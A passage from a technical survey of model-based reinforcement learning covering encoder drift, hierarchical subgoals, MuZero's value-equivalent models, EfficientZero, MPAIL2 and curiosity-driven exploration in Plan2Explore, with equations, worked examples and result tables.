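A designer can respond to drift by freezing the encoder, by training the objective on replayed data as the encoder changes, or by storing goals as images and re-encoding them whenever the agent needs them.

Freezing prevents drift but limits learning. When Nijjer froze the whole world model after the first task, in a single run that was stopped early, the agent never learned the second task because its imagined rollouts contained only the first. Si and Qin tested a less strict constraint in an image classifier that learned with replay, adding a penalty for any change in how the network represented images from the first task. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin note that a different penalty might interfere less with new learning. An encoder that has already trained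 on a wide range of data has less left to learn, so freezing it should also do less harm.

Training on replayed data kept Nijjer's reward heads accurate, but the agent has to store raw observations and rewards from every task it must remember and encode them again for each update. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to save storage by using a generative model to produce synthetic experience that resembles the old tasks. The reward head then stays accurate only to the extent that the synthetic experience is accurate.

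In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) report that an established method for agents with memory encodes 15,360 images per training batch, while their method, which stores the outputs of a fixed, pretrained encoder, encodes only 512. Much of that gap comes from batch size, since the older method also updates 20 times as many value estimates. Clark and colleagues also tried storing outputs of the agent's own changing encoder and letting them go out of date, which hurt performance only slightly. However, their agent still encoded the current image afresh, and its later layers could adapt to the outdated vectors, which a fixed reward function like $w$ can't do.

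A goal is easy to encode again when there is one photograph of it. After the quarter turn, the stored goal vector $(1, 0)$ is $\sqrt 2$ away from the cleared table, which is now at $(0, 1)$. Encoding the photograph with the new encoder reduces the distance to 0. A rotation preserves all other distances too, but real training can also stretch the latent space. If lighting starts to affect distances more than the position of a cup does, the photograph still marks the right point, but a planner may rank the situations around it differently. The method also requires a photograph, which some goals don't have.

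### Subgoals without a photograph

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning had already run into goals of this kind. In their agents, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. The subgoal $g$ is a vector in a learned latent space, and the low-level policy's reward is

$$r_t = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g \rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. When $\phi$ changes, the low-level policy gets a different reward for the same movement. The high-level policy is affected too, because choosing the same $g$ now sends the agent somewhere else. It outputs $g$ directly, so there is no image to encode again.

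*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments in which simulated robots learned $\phi$ and both policies together. Most competing methods made no progress. Drift may not be the main reason, since the encoder also had to learn from the behaviour of policies that were still poor.

In *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained $\phi$ to change little from one step to the next and more over longer intervals. They updated it as often as the low-level policy, so that the policy could follow the shifting reward. A successor called HESS, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, goes further and penalizes the shift itself:

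$$L_s = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\, \lVert \phi(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s) \rVert\big].$$

The weight $\lambda(s)$ is positive only for the 30 percent of recorded states that already fit the training objective best, so the encoder can still change freely on the others. Without the penalty, a simulated ant at the start of a maze needed a subgoal above its position in the latent space after 250,000 steps, but one to the right of it after 650,000. The penalty helped most when the ant saw the maze as an image, and less when it received its coordinates directly. Applying the penalty to too many states slowed learning a little.

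Drift also distorted HESS's record of where the ant had been. The agent counts visits to regions of the latent space to find new places, but counts from before an update refer to regions of the old space. HESS therefore also checks whether subgoals in a given direction have been reachable.

Later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single map $\phi$ with a probability distribution over maps, which gave more stable subgoals and better results than earlier methods. However, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, still calls interference between parts that learn together a fundamental challenge. Its most straightforward suggestion is to train them separately.

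Much recent work does this by freezing a pretrained model. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) freezes a pretrained sequence model and then trains a second network to steer it from one subgoal to the next. *Mind the Gap* (2026) and *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) each freeze a pretrained world model and train only the parts that propose subgoals.

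*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) generates a new subgoal at each replanning step instead of storing subgoals. A long-range model and a short-range model share one latent space, learned from recorded data before the robot starts work. The long-range model predicts a subgoal on the way to a goal image, and the short-range planner searches for movements that lead there. With this method, a real robot arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70 percent of trials, while a planner without subgoals never succeeded. This is evidence for planning with subgoals, but the comparison did not involve a changing encoder. Many of the remaining failures came from imprecise perception, such as errors in judging depth, which a fixed encoder can't learn to correct.

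## MuZero: latent states shaped only by reward, value and policy

Dreamer's latent state gets most of its content from reconstructing images. DeepMind's MuZero has no decoder, and its training requires the latent state to record a fact only if the fact helps predict reward, value or the agent's own choice of action.

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi by searching through moves, using the rules of the game as a perfect simulator. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), replaced that simulator with a learned model, so the same method could also play video games without being given their rules.

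### Three functions and a tree

MuZero's model consists of three functions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{representation:}\quad & z^0 = e(o_1, \dots, o_t)\\
\text{dynamics:}\quad & (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k)\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The representation function is the encoder, which in Atari games takes the last 32 frames and actions. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an imagined action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function returns a policy $p$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v$, the expected future reward.

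The planner is a tree search. Its root is $z^0$, and each branch is an imagined action. In each simulation, the search starts at the root and repeatedly picks the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\; p(a \mid z)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits, $Q$ is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. When the search picks an action it hasn't tried at that point in the tree, it calls the dynamics function once to create a new latent state. It then adds up the predicted rewards along the path, adds the discounted value of the new state, and updates $Q$ for every action on the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, the agent chooses among the root's actions according to how often the search visited each one.

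Training takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its start, and applies the dynamics function to the next five recorded actions. With $K = 5$, the loss is

$$
\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .
$$

The last term keeps the network's weights small. The others compare predictions with the observed reward $r$, a value target $G$, and the search's visit frequencies $\pi$. No term compares $z^k$ with the frame that followed, the encoding of that frame, or the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed the loss this way so that the agent could invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. Inside the tree, the search can consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended, and only learned predictions make it less likely to do so.

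Reward ties MuZero's latent states to the environment. The policy target comes from the agent's own search. In Atari, the value target comes partly from search too, because it adds the search's value estimate to several steps of observed reward. In board games, the value target is the final result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though its latent states were trained only to predict reward, value and policy. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for the best earlier agent, which had no model. It also beat SimPLe, an agent that predicts future frames, in every game where the two were compared.

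### What the model is free to get wrong

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition of the kind of accuracy that such a model needs. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states, the Bellman operator looks one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\quad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

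Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ be the same operator computed with a learned model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

Such a model can be wrong about what happens next as long as it gives the correct average for every function in $\mathcal V$. Suppose an action always leads to state 2, but the model predicts state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. If $\mathcal V$ contains only the function with values 0, 1 and 2 on the three states, the model's average is 1, which is correct. If $\mathcal V$ also contains the function with values 0, 1 and 4, the model's average for that function is 2 instead of 1, so the model is ruled out. Each additional independent function rules out more models. Requiring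 the averages to match for all policies and all functions leaves only the true model, which cannot discard any information about the environment.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the condition. They require only that each policy have the same long-run value in the model as in the environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Many different models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In one such model of a small grid world, the agent moves diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the errors cancel out and every policy keeps its correct value. The best policy in any model that gives every policy its correct value is provably optimal in the environment, and checking all deterministic policies is enough for this guarantee.

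A proper value equivalent model can also discard whole features of the world. If the state has two parts, $s = (x, y)$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$, the model may give $y$ any behaviour.

### The case for leaving things out

A network of limited size has to leave something out. Training it with a loss based on images can make it omit important details, such as the ball in Pong, and led DreamerV3 to encode irrelevant background videos. Training a model to predict reward encourages it to encode the ball but not the videos.

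Grimm and colleagues proved a general version of this point in their 2020 paper. Even if a restricted set of models contains one that is value equivalent to the environment, the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent. An agent that uses the best-fitting model would then plan with an inexact model even though the set contains one that is exact for its purposes. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues tested a related prediction by limiting the complexity of the models' transitions in the grid world. As the limit tightened, models that had to be right only about deterministic policies led to better plans than models that had to be right about all policies.

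MuZero's lead over SimPLe is consistent with this argument, although the two agents differ in many other ways. An agent that will only ever play one game for one score has little need for information that doesn't help it predict reward, value or policy.

### Two rooms and a vase

The button rewards the kitchen robot only for putting cups away, but the robot's owner may later want something else. Let $x$ describe the cups and let $y$ record whether a vase on the windowsill is whole or broken. Suppose two rooms differ only in the vase, and in each the robot is two steps from putting the last cup away, with rewards of 0 and then 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.9 in both rooms, and the best action is the same. An encoder can therefore map both rooms to one vector $z^*$ without making MuZero's predictions of reward, value and policy any less accurate.

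Now the owner decides that the vase matters, freezes the model and trains a new head $u$ on labelled photographs, with 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one. Both kinds of photograph arrive at the head as $z^*$. If they are equally common, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-u(z^*))^2 + \tfrac12\, u(z^*)^2,$$

which is smallest at $u(z^*) = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. More photographs can't reduce it. A planner that uses this head gives the same score to a plan that ends with the vase whole and one that ends with it in pieces, because no function of this latent state can express the owner's goal.

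Hibbard's framework also discards facts, but only those that don't affect what the agent observes. A model selected for predicting observations would have to track the vase, which is in plain view, whereas MuZero can leave it out because it never affects the reward.

Whether the model merges the two rooms depends on which policies it has to evaluate. A policy that puts cups away only if the vase is whole has a value of 0.9 in the room with the whole vase and 0 in the other, so a model that evaluates this policy correctly must encode whether the vase is whole. MuZero's training doesn't require the model to evaluate such a policy unless the agent already behaves that way.

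The button problem is worse in MuZero for the same reason. After the accident with its elbow, the robot predicts reward from the button alone. In Dreamer, reconstruction would still tend to keep the dishwasher in the latent state, where a corrected reward head could use it. MuZero's encoder could drop the dishwasher from its latent state.

The owner can undo the merger by also training the encoder on the labelled photographs. But that causes representation drift, so the reward, value and policy predictions need retraining on old experience. The dynamics function must also be trained on recordings of vases breaking, not just photographs of the result, to learn which movements break them.

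### How far the model can be trusted

The 2021 guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues show that a low MuZero loss guarantees small value errors only for the policy that collects the data. This result applies to a simplified version of the loss and assumes that value errors are reasonably smooth. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss for the values of stored past policies, MuZero's median Atari score improved slightly.

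He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured what happens with other policies. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted reward that the model predicts with the reward that the real environment gives:

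$$\Big|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r^{\,k+1} \Big| .$$

Even for the agent's current policy, the model's error was close to zero only over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Across all possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments and throughout training.

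Model errors hurt planning most when they concern policies better than the current one, because a search can't find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that it is good. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

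He and colleagues next tested the search. To isolate the model, they replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model. They also ran a "free search" that gave all actions equal prior probability instead of using the learned policy $p$. In Cart Pole, free search worked well with the true environment as its model but much worse with MuZero's model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, free search with MuZero's model failed completely. When they restored the learned policy, planning with MuZero's model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, planning brought no improvement.

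The search formula explains much of the policy's influence. Suppose a point in the tree has two actions, one already tried, whose $Q$ stays at 0.5, and one untried, which counts as 0. If $p$ gives each action a probability of one half, the search tries the second action in its third simulation. If $p$ gives the second action 1 percent, the search doesn't try it until about the 1,600th simulation, and an Atari search ends after 50. The model could therefore greatly overrate that action without affecting the agent's choice. He and colleagues confirmed in partly trained Cart Pole agents that searches guided by $p$ stayed closer to familiar actions and encountered smaller errors than unguided searches. Like Dreamer 4's penalty for leaving its human prior, the learned policy limits model exploitation, but it also limits how much the agent can discover by planning.

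These three environments are fairly simple, and the Go results look better. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving with longer searches and matched that of a search using the real rules. In Atari, by contrast, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly. Go has exact rules and a very large amount of self-play data, which may be why longer searches kept helping. But the Go searches also used the learned policy, so they don't show that the model is accurate about moves the agent would rarely consider.

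### Making predictions match the next image

Rewards give a model little to learn from, especially when they are rare. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for agents that get only two hours of play. Its main addition is a consistency loss. The dynamics function predicts the next latent state, the encoder computes a latent state from the real next frame, and training pulls the prediction toward the encoding, which is treated as fixed. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step, rather than just one reward. The loss covers five steps ahead.

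The table gives average scores over 26 Atari games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. EfficientZero's other changes include predicting the sum of rewards over several steps, because it is hard to predict exactly when a player in Pong will lose a point.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
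| EfficientZero without summed rewards | 1.482 | 0.552 |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance the most. To find out why, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and used a decoder to turn latent states back into images. Without the consistency loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current frame from the encoder's output, but not future frames from the states that the dynamics function predicted. With the loss, it could reconstruct both, at least roughly.

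This qualifies the vase example. The encoder had kept much more than its loss required, so MuZero's training allows the two rooms to be merged but doesn't always merge them. But the decoder couldn't read the predicted states, which are the ones a planner scores. A head trained on photographs might recognize a broken vase in the current image and still be useless for judging a plan. The evidence is a handful of reconstructed frames, and the decoder may have failed because the dynamics function stored the information in a different form rather than losing it. A head trained only on encoded images would have trouble in either case.

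A consistency loss also doesn't ensure that the encoder represents the vase. If the encoder maps both rooms to $z^*$ and the dynamics function predicts $z^*$, the loss is zero. The loss helps predicted states preserve only the information that the encoder retains. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every situation to the same vector, a central concern for joint-embedding models such as LeWorldModel.

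TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling continuous movements, such as a robot arm's, has no decoder either and combines latent prediction with reward and value losses. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), stable training depends on a normalization step that divides the latent state into groups of numbers and makes each group positive and sum to 1. This keeps the latent state from growing without limit, but wouldn't by itself stop an encoder from giving every situation the same vector.

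### A collapse in four of five runs

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, found a case in which reward and value losses harmed the latent state. Their robot agent, MPAIL2, receives no rewards. It sees recordings of a task and learns a reward function $r$ that scores pairs of successive latent states, by making the following difference large:

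$$\mathbb E_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[r(z, z')\big] - \mathbb E_{\text{robot's experience}}\big[r(z, z')\big].$$

A further term keeps $r$ from changing too steeply. The demonstrations serve as a fixed reference, while the reward function keeps changing as the robot's behaviour improves. MPAIL2 trains its encoder and dynamics only to predict future latent states, so the reward does not affect them. With this design, a real robot arm learned in under 40 minutes to pick up a block and put it down in the right place, and its best checkpoint succeeded in 82 percent of trials.

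In a simulated block-pushing task, Han and colleagues also let the reward and value losses train the encoder, as TD-MPC2 does. They kept the latent-prediction loss and scaled the new gradients to match it, so that neither would dominate. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations collapsed to nearly a single point for part of the training. This never happened in unmodified MPAIL2. During a collapse, the learned reward could no longer distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own experience. If both map to the same point, the two averages above are equal for every possible $r$, and the reward gives the robot no learning signal. Average successes over all of training fell from 244 to 100, and the three runs that stayed collapsed longest hardly ever succeeded.

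The experiment combined reward and value gradients, so it doesn't show which caused the collapse. It also provides little evidence about MuZero or TD-MPC2 in their usual setting, where the environment supplies a fixed reward function. The risk is greater for agents that learn their reward function while still learning to represent the world, because the encoder and the reward function then adjust to each other.

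### After MuZero

Recent overviews treat this family as one of the main branches of the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers MuZero together with EfficientZero and TD-MPC-style planning, and *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, covers the MuZero series alongside joint-embedding models and models that reconstruct observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents TD-MPC2 as a point where earlier approaches converge. Theory still lags behind practice. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) seeks guarantees that MuZero-style learning works in systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, which are far simpler than an Atari game.

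EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 add latent prediction to MuZero's task losses, and MPAIL2 trains its encoder without any task loss. Han and colleagues give some evidence that such a latent state is easier to reuse. After their robot had learned to push a block one way, it reached its best performance at pushing the other way in about 60 episodes, compared with 140 from scratch. On the corresponding change to the pick-and-place task, its best success rate was 94 percent, compared with 53 percent from scratch. But they transferred the reward, value and policy networks along with the encoder, and they didn't run the same test on an encoder shaped by reward. The new tasks also involved the same blocks as the old ones, so no new goal depended on anything that had been irrelevant before.

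## Plan2Explore: curiosity as disagreement between latent predictions

If the owner doesn't yet know which jobs the kitchen robot will do next month, no task reward can guide what it learns about the kitchen. Even with a known task, a robot that never earns the reward by chance has nothing to learn from. Designers can instead give the agent an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for learning about its environment. The agent computes this reward from its own model, so it needs no button press, label or goal image.

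### Prediction error as a reward

The simplest version rewards the agent for being surprised. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the reward

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ is an encoder, $\hat\phi(o_{t+1})$ is a prediction made from $\phi(o_t)$ and the action, and $\eta$ sets the scale. As the agent learns to predict the results of its movements, they stop earning reward and it tries others. With no other reward, the agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

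An agent that predicts raw pixels would keep failing to predict how leaves move in a breeze, even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained $\phi$ so that another network could predict the agent's action from $\phi(o_t)$ and $\phi(o_{t+1})$. The leaves don't help predict the action, so $\phi$ doesn't need to encode them.

### A television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran such agents in 54 environments. With Pathak's features, the agents scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although their training did not use the points. In Breakout, for example, losing brings back the original wall of bricks, which the agent can already predict, so it learns to stay alive.

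Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently after long training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares an agent caught by the television to a gambler at a slot machine, because the agent finds a source of randomness and keeps watching it.

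Features that leave out the leaves don't solve this problem. The picture changes when the agent uses the remote control, so it gives a clue to which action the agent took. Suppose one feature of the picture is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The best prediction is 0, so the squared error stays at 1 however long the agent watches. By contrast, the agent gets reward from a cupboard only until it has learned what is inside.

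### Five predictions of the next image

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed rewarding an agent when several predictions differ from one another, whether or not any of them is right. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined this idea with an early version of Dreamer and called the resulting agent Plan2Explore.

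Alongside the world model, Plan2Explore trains five small networks. Each takes the latent state $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the 1,024 features that the encoder will compute from the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they tend to agree where the agent has plenty of experience and disagree where it has little. For a single feature, let $\mu_k$ be the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ the average prediction. The reward is the variance

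$$D(z_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2, \qquad K = 5,$$

combined over all the features.

This formula doesn't use the next image, so the agent can compute the reward inside an imagined rollout. Its actor can learn to head for a cupboard several steps away because the networks' predictions of what is inside disagree. Once the robot opens the cupboard, the networks train on what the camera recorded, their disagreement falls, and the actor learns to go elsewhere.

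Dream-MPC's penalty keeps its plans away from disagreement. Plan2Explore seeks disagreement out, because visiting such states produces the data that correct the model.

### From information gain to variance

Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from expected information gain, the amount that the next observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. This makes Plan2Explore a practical relative of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. Let $y$ be the features of the next image and $w$ the unknown parameters of the best model. Then

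$$I(y; w \mid z_t, a_t) = H(y \mid z_t, a_t) - H(y \mid w, z_t, a_t),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about $y$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew $w$, which is noise. The difference is what the agent can still learn.

Three approximations lead from here to the variance:

1. The five networks stand in for all the models the agent considers possible, with equal probability.
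2. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_k$ and the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The noise term is then the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximize the first term.
3. The entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians has no simple formula, but it grows as their means move apart, so the agent maximizes the variance of the means.

A short calculation shows how close the last approximation is. For one feature, let $V$ be the average squared distance of the five means from $\bar\mu$, which is $D$ apart from a constant factor. The mixture has variance $\sigma^2 + V$, and no distribution with that variance has higher entropy than a Gaussian. Therefore

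$$I \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(2\pi e(\sigma^2+V)\big) - \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big) \;=\; \tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{V}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

When $V$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the information gain is close to this bound, which is about $V/2\sigma^2$, so variance is a good substitute. When $V$ is large, variance overstates the gain. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) points out that an observation can at most identify which of the five networks is right. That is worth $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. Raising $V$ from $0.01\sigma^2$ to $100\sigma^2$ therefore multiplies Plan2Explore's reward by 10,000 but the information gain by at most about 320. As a result, a few large disagreements can dominate the total reward of a rollout.

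The agent stops getting reward for watching the television because networks trained on squared error learn to predict the average outcome. If each network in effect averages $n$ randomly chosen frames, its prediction for the $\pm1$ feature has a variance of about $1/n$. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.1 after ten frames and 0.001 after a thousand, while the prediction error stays near 1.

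Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested this with images of handwritten digits. Each 0 led to another 0, and each 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough data, the variance fell almost to zero in both cases, but the prediction error stayed higher after a 1. In a maze with a television, their agent also did better than one rewarded for prediction error. But the agent still earns reward for watching the television until the networks have learned its average output. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) argues that rewards based on uncertainty therefore waste many samples before the agent moves on.

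### A task that arrives after the exploration

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on simulated control tasks, with only camera images as input. In the zero-shot test, the agent explored for 3.5 million steps without a task. They then supplied a reward function, used it to label the recorded experience, and trained a reward head and a new actor without further steps in the environment. In the few-shot test, the agent explored for one million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. The table gives average scores out of 1,000. Dreamer received the task reward throughout.

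| Test | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random exploration | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Few-shot, 8 tasks | 644 | 538 | 155 | 700 |

In 2020 these were the best results for agents that explored without a task reward. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience averaged 259 in the few-shot test, so planning further ahead mattered a great deal. Despite Plan2Explore's strong averages, random exploration led to better zero-shot scores on four of the 20 tasks, and on Quadruped Walk, Plan2Explore scored 183 to Dreamer's 921.

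Another test shows why exploring without a task can be useful. Sekar and colleagues collected data with a Dreamer agent as it learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward. When they used those data to train the cheetah to run backward or flip over, it did about as badly as with data from random exploration. Plan2Explore's data worked for all of these tasks. Its curiosity objective determined which experience the world model learned from, and the reward function supplied later defined the task.

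### What newer agents use

Some designers still use latent disagreement. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it to pretrain a world model for driving. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in a DreamerV3 agent, and disagreement was among the best for zero-shot performance on 25 control tasks. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, plain prediction error did very well zero-shot, but the best agent after task practice used a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's whole experience. After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. Those steps don't include the five million it had already spent exploring. None of these environments contained a noisy television, and its absence favours prediction error.

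Joseph and colleagues' reward, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), starts from Plan2Explore's disagreement and subtracts the part that earlier steps in the same imagined rollout already account for, so a plan can't earn full credit 15 times for looking into the same cupboard. In three grid-world puzzles with a noisy television, CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded, with CIG succeeding more often, while the success rates of five other methods fell to almost zero.

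One of those five was random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network on the next observation, and its prediction error is the reward. OpenAI called this method immune to the noisy television because the fixed network's output is deterministic given the observation, but the predictor may still be wrong about a random picture unlike those it has trained on.

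CIG doesn't clearly improve on Plan2Explore either. Keller and colleagues measured how much each kind of exploration improved later task performance, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Across nine settings, the average gain was 19.8 points for disagreement and 10.7 for CIG.

Other agents tie curiosity to the task. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) gives a bonus for disagreement about predicted rewards instead of latent features. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, compare the predicted returns of several imagined action sequences. They scale the spread of these returns by how much the return varies when the model repeats the actor's own sequence, so they need no ensemble. Such agents waste less time on irrelevant details, but they have little reason to find out whether a vase can break if the current task doesn't depend on it.

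Hou and colleagues reward learning progress, the fall in the model's prediction error since its last update. Watching noise brings no progress, so it should earn no reward. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds an exploration term to the planner's cost function. Without it, the success rate in a large maze fell by six or seven percentage points, though each figure comes from a single run.

### Twice the scale, four times the reward

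Suppose the five networks predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one feature. Their variance is 0.025. If the encoder doubles all its features and the networks learn the new values, they predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and the variance is 0.1. The reward is four times as large, although neither the kitchen nor the robot's knowledge of it has changed.

Doubling the features would not change the true information gain, because it quadruples both $V$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so $V/\sigma^2$ stays the same. Plan2Explore treats $\sigma^2$ as a constant and leaves it out, so its reward depends on the scale of the latent features.

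Multiplying the curiosity reward by four everywhere doesn't change which policy is best if curiosity is the only reward, but it can if there is also a task reward. For example, if a robot earns a task reward of 0.05 for putting away a cup and a curiosity reward of 0.025 for opening the cupboard, putting away the cup earns more. Multiplying the curiosity reward by four raises it to 0.1, so opening the cupboard then earns more.

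Uneven changes to the latent features affect exploration even when there is no task. Suppose one feature represents cups and another represents shadows. Opening the cupboard produces a variance of 0.04 in the predictions of the cup feature, and moving a lamp produces 0.02 in those of the shadow feature. If the encoder doubles only the shadow feature, its variance quadruples to 0.08, and the robot moves the lamp instead of opening the cupboard. If the encoder discards the cup feature, opening the cupboard produces no reward because the networks no longer predict anything about cups. The robot then has no incentive to collect the experience that might show what its encoder is missing.

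The encoder also must not learn from the curiosity reward, or it could increase the reward by enlarging its features. Learning from the prediction networks' training loss would instead push it to shrink its features, because smaller features are easier to predict. Keller and colleagues prevent both the reward and the loss from training the world model, and *InDRiVE* prevents the loss from doing so.

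The encoder still changes during ordinary training. In the earlier example of a quarter turn, the latent state of a cleared table moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. A network that still predicts $(1,0)$ has a squared error of 2, so an agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for revisiting a familiar table. Five networks that all predict $(1,0)$ don't disagree, so Plan2Explore is less sensitive to such a sudden change, though the networks may disagree while they relearn.

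### Normalized rewards and frozen targets

The most common correction is to rescale the reward. Both of Burda and colleagues' 2018 papers divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. Sekar and colleagues multiplied their reward by 10,000 because this improved performance in some environments, but they didn't normalize it. Keller and colleagues kept the factor of 10,000, but DreamerV3's scaling of returns largely cancels it.

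The formulas of some newer rewards account for changes in the scale of the latent features. The table shows what happens after every latent feature doubles in value and the networks adjust.

| Intrinsic reward | Effect of the doubling |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Four times as large |
| Plan2Explore's variance | Four times as large |
| CIG | Increases by $\ln 4$ at every step |
| Learning progress, computed on latent features | No change |
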